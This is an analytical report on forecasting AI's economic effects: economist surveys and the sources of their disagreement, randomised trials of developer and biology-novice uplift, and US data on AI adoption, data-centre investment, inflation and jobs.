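Economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they forecast growth of 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Their growth forecast is low because they expect moderate progress to add only 0.6 percentage points compared with slow progress. Weighting their 2025–2029 growth forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the chance they gave each gives about 2.5%. Even that is optimistic by professional standards, since eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

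If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect large but not unprecedented changes. The US last had a decade of growth above 3.5% from 1992 to 2001. If growth rose gradually from 3.3% to 3.5%, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the overall forecast. The share of adults who work or are looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. The researchers attribute roughly half of that decline, about 10 million people, to AI. Unemployment would be only 6%, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of US wealth, up from 71%.

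The economists' most common written explanation for expecting so little growth from such capable AI was delayed adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of the gains, or thought that shortages of energy, chips and data centres would hold AI back. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote about the years to 2030. Some worried that rapid progress could itself reduce growth, through social unrest, mass departures from the workforce or a catastrophe.

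*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the people with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, for instance because it is unclear whether it would include production in outer space.

The economists expected AI use to lag behind AI capabilities. They estimated that people used generative AI in about 3% of working hours in 2024. Even under rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030, they expected that share to be 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

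If AI's effects were only delayed, growth should be higher later, but the economists' forecast for the late 2040s is hardly higher than the one for the late 2020s. They may think that bottlenecks or other obstacles would permanently limit the gains. Or they may expect a boom in the 2030s that ends by 2045, which would not appear in the results because the survey covered only two five-year periods. The earlier period also ends in 2029, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so most of the growth in the 3.3% forecast would occur before the most capable systems existed.

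The survey closed in February 2026, before Ajeya Cotra found that AI was reaching software milestones faster than she had predicted. The 14% chance of rapid progress therefore looks out of date, but the growth forecasts that assume rapid progress may not be. That same month, the institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its regular survey of experts, some of the same questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with a median of 10% in the main survey, but predicted similar growth for the late 2020s if it happened (3.0%).

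### Outcomes that respond more to AI

LEAP members have also forecast outcomes other than growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives their median forecasts from June and July 2026. They expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Their forecasts for US life expectancy in 2100 are 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. They expect life satisfaction worldwide to hardly change in any scenario. It was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6.

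These experts thought that knowing how fast AI will progress would help a great deal in forecasting malaria deaths but hardly at all in forecasting happiness. They expected average happiness worldwide to stay flat, partly because the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had barely changed it. Their forecast for malaria deaths does not rest on drug discovery alone. Many doubted that new treatments would save lives quickly in places with poor health systems, and some thought that AI would help by reducing poverty.

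The same experts expected growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Their 5% forecast is well above the 3.5% in the main survey. However, it covers more countries, and economists made up less than a quarter of LEAP's experts when the panel answered the growth questions in February.

### Splitting up the uncertainty

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from uncertainty about AI. Each respondent had forecast growth twice, once overall and once assuming rapid AI progress. Each time, they gave a central forecast, a low one (with a 10% chance that growth would be lower) and a high one (with a 10% chance that it would be higher). The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three numbers. From the two curves and the chance of rapid progress, they calculated the growth forecast each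 person's answers implied for slow or moderate progress, treated as one scenario. They excluded people whose answers were inconsistent.

Next, they pooled the curves. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to its average probability, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's curve. Using the law of total variance, they divided the spread of the results into four parts. For growth in 2025–2029, the economists' figures were:

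| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues compare the 16.1% with the 0.3% and conclude that economists disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do to the economy and much less about whether it will arrive.

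The last two rows add up to 5.2%, which is the average reduction in variance from learning whether progress will be rapid. The standard deviation would fall from 1.49 to about 1.46 percentage points. Learning that progress will be rapid would raise it to 1.98, because the economists are much less sure what happens in that case.

Most of the 78.7% may have little to do with AI. Recessions, wars and epidemics would make five-year growth hard to predict even if AI stopped improving. If progress is slow or moderate, the standard deviation is still 1.36. The researchers did not collect forecasts for an economy without further AI progress, so they cannot separate uncertainty about AI from ordinary uncertainty. Still, Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that hundreds of economists said in July that they find AI hard to predict.

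Ordinary disagreements, such as those about immigration or trade, also inflate the 16.1%. We can roughly correct for this using Karger and colleagues' more detailed results. The economists' average forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points if progress is slow or moderate and about 0.9 points if it is rapid. If all the disagreement in the slow and moderate case is ordinary, and there is just as much ordinary disagreement in the rapid case, then about 4% of the total variance remains after subtracting it. This is a quarter of the published figure but still more than ten times the 0.3%.

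The comparison has a less obvious weakness. With two scenarios, the variance between them is

p(1 − p)d²

where p is the average chance of rapid progress and d is the gap in average growth between the scenarios. Here p is 0.14 and d is about one percentage point. Suppose the economists had disagreed about AI as violently as possible, with 14% of them certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it would not happen. Disagreement about AI would still have made up only about 5% of the variance. The 0.3% is therefore small mainly because economists expect the scenarios to produce similar growth, and would be small even if they held wildly different views about AI. If d were five points and nothing else changed, the variance between scenarios would be almost 60% of the total.

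The exact shares also depend on how the researchers grouped the scenarios. They combined slow and moderate progress, so any dispute over which of those two will happen counted as disagreement within a scenario. Using the median growth rates for all three scenarios, the variance between scenarios is about 8.5% of the total instead of 5.2%, which does not change the conclusion.

In the pooled calculation, growth above 10% counted as 10%. This cap probably matters little for economists and more for AI experts. For someone who expects 20% growth, it cuts the squared distance from an average of 2.5% by more than four-fifths. About a quarter of AI experts had a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s under rapid progress. Their growth forecasts change the most if powerful AI arrives, and the cap makes the measured change smaller.

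Growth also seems to be an unusual subject. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation across all of LEAP's questions, compared with about a sixth for growth here. The long record of US growth may make forecasts more similar. Karger and colleagues displayed that record prominently while people answered, and they acknowledge that it may have kept some forecasts too close to past growth rates.

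### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham came to the opposite conclusion by comparing published forecasts. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists how much various authors expect AI to add to growth each year. For example, Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast was 1.5 percentage points, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek expected 2.8. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks the forecasters mostly agree about adoption and how easily AI can substitute for people, but have very different AI systems in mind.

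This fits the two ends of the debate well, because Acemoglu assumes far weaker AI than the models with explosive growth do, but it fits less well where economists assume similar AI. In a model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, growth rises to 15% a year when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. At that rate, an economy would take about 15 months to gain the 19% that Jones and Tonetti expect in total from infinitely productive AI doing all cognitive work.

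The survey provides another test, because economists and AI experts assign almost the same probabilities to the three scenarios. Weighting the economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s by their own probabilities gives an average of 2.6%, and using the AI experts' probabilities instead gives the same result. Weighting the AI experts' growth forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives 3.6%. These figures are approximate because they average medians, and the AI experts' own overall forecast was 3.0%. The two groups therefore differ almost entirely in the growth they expect from a given scenario. Cunningham notes a similar pattern in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), where he writes that forecasts on forecasting markets show large gains in capability but small economic effects.

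However, part of this difference may be about AI. The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not in the 20 years after that. An AI expert who supposes rapid progress by 2030 may imagine far more capable systems by 2045, while an economist imagines much the same systems in wider use. In the calculation, this would count as a disagreement about economics. The same problem arises to a lesser degree for 2030, because one person may picture AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress while another pictures AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think such differences were limited. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined better software and worse robots. But in several economic models, growth depends heavily on whether machines can do physical work.

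The two studies also cover different people. Cunningham's list includes people who chose to publish on AI and growth, some of whom hold extreme views. Half of the surveyed economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, so they disagreed little about AI. They also weren't a typical sample of their profession. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. Only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented kinds of economists, such as North Americans and those with long experience, which lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. Weighting can't correct for differences between people who will spend eight hours on such a survey and people who won't.

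On balance, the evidence favours Karger and colleagues' account of disputes among economists and between economists and the AI experts they surveyed. Cunningham may still be right about the widest public disagreements, such as those between Acemoglu and people who expect growth of 20% or more.

Better conditional forecasts could settle more of this. Researchers could specify AI's abilities through 2050, with separate scenarios for software and robots, and recruit more people who expect explosive growth. If the growth forecasts then moved much closer together, Cunningham would be largely right. If they stayed apart, researchers could also specify adoption, for example by asking respondents to suppose that people use AI in 60% of working hours. Any disagreement this removed would have been about adoption, and the rest would be about what AI adds to output once people use it.

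Repeating the survey as AI improves would also help, although small changes in the overall forecast would reveal little. LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the main survey's economists did, yet both groups' overall forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%. Growth forecasts differ by one percentage point between scenarios, so making rapid progress ten percentage points more likely should raise the overall forecast by only 0.1 points, and the matching forecasts don't prove that beliefs about AI are irrelevant.

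The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check over time whose predictions were most accurate. It will need to compare actual growth with the forecasts for the level AI reaches in 2030, because growth of 2.5% could result from slow AI progress with larger effects than economists expected or from rapid progress with smaller effects.

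## Controlled trials of people working with capable models

The scenarios in the economists' survey described AI that does its tasks about as reliably as a professional. People who use real systems can't assume that reliability, or tell from a benchmark score how much faster or better they will work. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. It depends on the model, but also on who uses it, how they use it and how well they would have done without AI.

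The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or which tasks people may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so any large difference in their results is probably due to AI. Researchers have run such trials in software and biology, where models already had impressive test scores.

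### Experienced programmers in early 2025

In one early experiment, programmers worked 56% faster with AI, but their task was to write a very basic web server, an exercise that probably appears many times in a model's training data. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), tested AI on real work instead. The 16 developers in the study each contributed regularly to a large open-source project (software whose code is public). On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

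The developers listed jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and most used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. The researchers measured the effect of AI as

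(average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1

Jobs took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers' forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell which jobs would be long, even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

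Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more giving the AI instructions, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

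Some of these reasons also help explain the measurement gap. Many software benchmarks count a task as finished when the code passes automated tests. In a preliminary check, AI agents working alone on some of the same projects often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such code might pass all of a benchmark's tests, but a developer would still have to finish it.

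The trial's result also depended on what the researchers measured. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for work of the same expected length. Because they took 19% longer, this was about 24% more code per hour (1.47/1.19). A researcher who counted lines would therefore have reported a gain in productivity.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The raw difference in times was 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted it downwards because, judging by the developers' own forecasts, the jobs randomly assigned to be done with AI were somewhat harder. They also warned that AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how AI affects programmers' work, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them.

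### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. By the time it published the results, it no longer trusted them, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The estimates from the two trials were:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
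|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone cannot rule out that AI made no difference. The larger problem is that many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of those who did were holding back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said that working without AI was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

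Suppose a developer has 100 jobs that would take equally long without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and saves 5% on the other 60, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer keeps 30 of the 40 jobs that AI helps most with out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 70 is only about 11%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the jobs in the trial, but the researchers wanted to know about all 100.

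After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest of these jobs, work without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who used AI agents often did something else while the agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long a job had taken.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion that the missing jobs would have shown larger gains. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

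The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but not proof. The developers in the earlier trial also liked AI while it was slowing them down, and some said the work took less effort with it. Such trials also become harder to run as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

### Faster work and more valuable work

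METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they were producing, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The difference arises partly because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and AI can build a data dashboard in 2 hours that would take 20 hours by hand. The dashboard is worth as much as 3 hours of the researcher's ordinary work, so it is worth building only with AI. With AI, the researcher spends 38 hours on ordinary work and 2 hours on the dashboard. The same output would have taken 58 hours without AI, so the researcher appears to work 1.45 times as fast. But the week's output is worth 41 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, a gain of only 2.5%.

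Even the survey answers about value may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trials, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The developers in the first trial had a similar belief at the time. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually working more slowly with it.

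METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published at the end of November 2026, describes a newer trial in which no one had to work without AI. This pilot randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more recent Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

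Because all participants worked on the same task, they could not hold back the jobs that suited AI best. The comparison is unusually useful to forecasters because it measures how much people's results improve when one model replaces another. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured goal. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show the total uplift from either model.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

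Models overtook specialists on written biology tests in early 2025. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI companies and governments worried that such models could help untrained people make biological weapons. But the tests only measured the models' knowledge and didn't measure what a beginner could do with it.

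In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

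Experts had taken four of the eight tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those. Yet the novices often did worse than the AI on its own. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49%, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. However, they beat the models on one set of very hard general questions.

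The study's headline figure is less reliable than it looks. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and the researchers alternated them between AI and the internet alone instead of assigning them at random. On one of the longer tasks, AI gave no advantage, possibly because everyone had received a research paper with the key information.

Active Site, a nonprofit research organisation, tested whether the advantage would carry over to a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight-week trial, run from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

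Participants worked by themselves for 39 sessions of four hours each. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials but hardly any instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Three core tasks represented skills needed to make a virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The success rates come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

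| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome was the proportion of people who completed all three core tasks, and four did so with AI and five without. This difference means nothing by itself, because two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. But the trial makes a very large uplift unlikely. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as it did for accuracy on the computer-based problems, about 17 people in the AI group should have finished instead of four.

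Some other results weakly suggest that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who gets ahead early is likely to stay ahead. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

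AI seems to have helped most with getting started and following a routine, while nearly everyone still failed at the hardest steps. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced it would have helped them.

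### What experts had predicted

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column shows the forecast for the AI group divided by the forecast for the internet-only group.

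| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists also expected the smallest proportional gain from AI. Their main mistake was overestimating beginners, whom they expected to succeed four or five times as often as they did, even without AI. The groups are small and a ratio of two medians is a rough measure, so this comparison doesn't establish who understood AI best. But it suggests that a wrong belief about the people using AI can lead someone to badly mispredict their results.

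The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results of the trial, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute also asked them to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. This hypothetical fivefold uplift roughly doubled their original median estimate, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Many other things would have to happen before a successful laboratory exercise led to an outbreak, and outbreaks can have causes that do not involve novices or AI.

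### Small samples, old models and the wrong people

The laboratory trial had far less statistical power than its designers intended. They had planned for 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the internet-only group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

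The models tested are also out of date. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, says that a team of four had to focus on it for more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The results from 2025 therefore don't establish a limit on what people can do with AI today.

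Old trials are more useful as evidence about the measurement gap. The models in the laboratory trial had already outscored specialists on written tests, so the trial shows how large the gap could be at that level of test performance. Later trials can show whether it is shrinking. In software it may have shrunk within a year, if the estimates for METR's returning developers are roughly right. Forecasters who had seen the laboratory results expected 7% of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had earlier expected too much of AI, and may then have overreacted to a single small trial. The success rate without AI will probably stay useful for longer, because it depends much less on the latest models. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean in practice.

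A different objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist can ask better questions and notice when a model is wrong, so experts may benefit more from AI, and sooner. If so, a trial with novices could show little uplift even if AI is already helping more dangerous people. Hong and colleagues think differences in expertise may explain part of the gap between their results and the benchmarks. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, though he expects these to be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

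The software trials complicate this objection. Most earlier studies found that less experienced workers gained more from AI, and in METR's first trial AI slowed veterans down more on jobs they knew well. Expertise seems to make people better at using AI's answers but also less in need of help. If so, an expert would gain most from AI just outside their own speciality, where they can still judge an answer but could not easily have produced it. Neither trial tested this. For security, even a small uplift for novices could also matter, because they vastly outnumber experts.

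Critics can also argue that the laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt, or that it was harder. Participants didn't have to find equipment or materials, or combine the separate tasks into a single project. But they couldn't ask other people for help, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. Real users may have months to learn, and better software built around the models.

### From uplift to wider effects

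Even a large and perfectly run trial would measure something narrower than impact. Let Y₁ be a person's result with AI and Y₀ the same person's result without it. Nobody can observe both at once, but with random assignment the difference between the two groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of

E[Y₁ − Y₀]

which is the average uplift among people like the participants. This holds only if one person's use of AI does not change anyone else's result. In a small trial that is usually a reasonable assumption, but when AI spreads through a company or an economy it often fails.

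Suppose ten programmers each submit ten code changes a week, and reviewers have time to review and accept 100. Five of the programmers, chosen at random, then get AI and start submitting 20 changes each. The reviewers now receive 150 changes a week and still accept only 100, in proportion to what each person submits. Programmers with AI get about 13.3 changes accepted and the others about 6.7. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that AI doubles output, but the company produces as much as before, because the programmers with AI gained only by taking up review time that the others would have had.

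Real companies seem to have a milder form of this problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive at writing code, but their firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Reviewing had become a bottleneck, which would be easy to miss in a trial of individual programmers.

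The same problem can affect studies of real workplaces. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and estimated that those who adopted AI agents got about 24% more code changes accepted than they would have otherwise. The study is far larger than METR's trials and covers ordinary work, but the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and busier programmers were more likely to try them, so the researchers had to estimate what the adopters would have done without agents. They also stress that counting accepted changes doesn't measure the value those changes deliver. If the adopters' extra changes delayed their colleagues' work, Microsoft as a whole gained less than 24% per adopter.

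Researchers can deal with part of the problem by randomising larger units, such as companies. A comparison between companies with and without AI would then include the effects of crowded review queues. The Swedish mammography trial came closer to this by comparing two ways of running a screening service and counting the cancers each found. But companies compete, so a firm that can write software at half the cost might win customers from its rivals, whereas if every firm could do so, prices would fall and customers might receive most of the benefit. Wages, training and laws would also change, for firms with and without AI alike. To measure those effects with a trial, researchers would need many separate economies and the power to decide which got AI.

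## What economic data show as capabilities rise

Since nobody can run that trial, economists look for AI's effects in ordinary records of spending, prices, jobs and output. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, broadly reviewed the US evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, published in November 2026 with most of the analysis finished in June. They found that people and firms are adopting AI quickly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Its effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity seem small so far, although the researchers think AI will probably raise productivity a great deal in the long run. They found much clearer effects on investment and prices.

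### Many users, little use

Surveys of AI use at work produce very different figures. TechInformed describes three from the end of 2025. In one, about 18% of US firms used AI; in another, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs; and in the third, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

All three can be roughly right, because large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. Suppose an economy has 100 firms. The 18 that use AI have 100 workers each, and the other 82 have six each. Then 18% of firms use AI, but they employ 1,800 of the 2,292 workers, or 79%. If about half of those 1,800 people use AI themselves, about 40% of all workers do. The surveys also differ in how much AI a firm must use to count as an adopter, and managers don't always know how their staff use AI.

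More than 40% of workers used AI at work in early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve paper. Firms mostly use AI in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance. They use it relatively little in research and development, where it might contribute most to long-run growth.

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found the same pattern across occupations. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. Between the same two thresholds, the share of individual job tasks drops much more steeply, from more than 40% to less than 3%.

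People may be able to get much more out of current models. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated how much time a chatbot could save on each of about 19,000 tasks in a US government list. They had a language model play a worker doing the task with a chatbot's help, and recorded how long each step would take with and without it. By this measure, current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. But for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings, people hardly used Claude, Anthropic's model. Apart from limits such as the need for physical work, the main obstacles were private data that workers could not share and company systems that the chatbot could not access.

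The 79% probably overstates the unused potential, because a simulated worker doesn't get bored, distrust the answer or have to explain a mistake to a client. People may also use a different chatbot for some of these tasks. Still, both main obstacles would remain even with a better model. Wan and colleagues also cite a finding that about 40% of benchmarking effort goes into subjects such as mathematics and coding, though related occupations make up only 3.5% of US jobs. Rising benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about most people's work.

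In a survey reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives said that AI had made their firms more productive and that they expected further gains, particularly in finance and highly skilled services. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived, as was also true for the programmers in METR's first trial.

### Data centres and the price of electronics

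Investment has grown much faster than use. According to 金融界, companies planned more than $1 trillion of new US data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. Carollo and colleagues use projects announced by May 2026 to forecast that data-centre investment will pass a yearly rate of $880 billion, more than 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027. The forecast assumes the projects get built, but some local governments have restricted them because of their electricity and water needs, and the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

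The effect on US growth is smaller than the spending, because about half of the money pays for imports. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Morgan Stanley expects large cloud companies to spend $946 billion in 2026, $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. Spending would therefore rise 75% in 2027 but only 7% in 2028, so most of its contribution to growth would be over by 2028, even though spending would be at a record.

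The building boom also affects people who never use AI. Data centres need memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards, and suppliers cannot expand quickly enough to keep prices down. In the year to March 2026, US consumer prices for a category that includes computers, cameras and video equipment rose by almost 8%, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. If such a category made up 2% of household spending, a swing of 11 percentage points would add about 0.2 points to inflation. Software prices also rose, perhaps because companies were charging for new AI features.

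Carollo and colleagues conclude that these price rises have increased overall inflation, though only modestly so far. They also cite research on the consumer categories that depend most on the same inputs as data centres. Since January 2025, inflation in those categories has been about five percentage points higher than in the typical category. Tariffs may explain some of that gap, since many of these goods are imported. By November 2026 Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, was blaming the boom for part of an inflation rate he called "disturbingly high" (CBS News, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*, 2026).

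Benchmark scores would not have helped anyone predict that computers would become more expensive. That required knowing how much companies would invest in anticipation of demand for AI and how slowly chip factories expand. Someone who knew in 2023 how good the models of 2026 would be might well have predicted lower inflation, since better AI should make many services cheaper to produce. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) calls that possible but not yet evident. It finds that data-centre investment is pushing interest rates up, though a fall in housing investment is offsetting this for now.

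### Two ways to look for missing jobs

Most studies of AI and jobs first rate occupations by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up. As Brookings explains, researchers then check whether employment has changed differently in the more exposed occupations.

The best-known study of this kind, Stanford's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees each month. It found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

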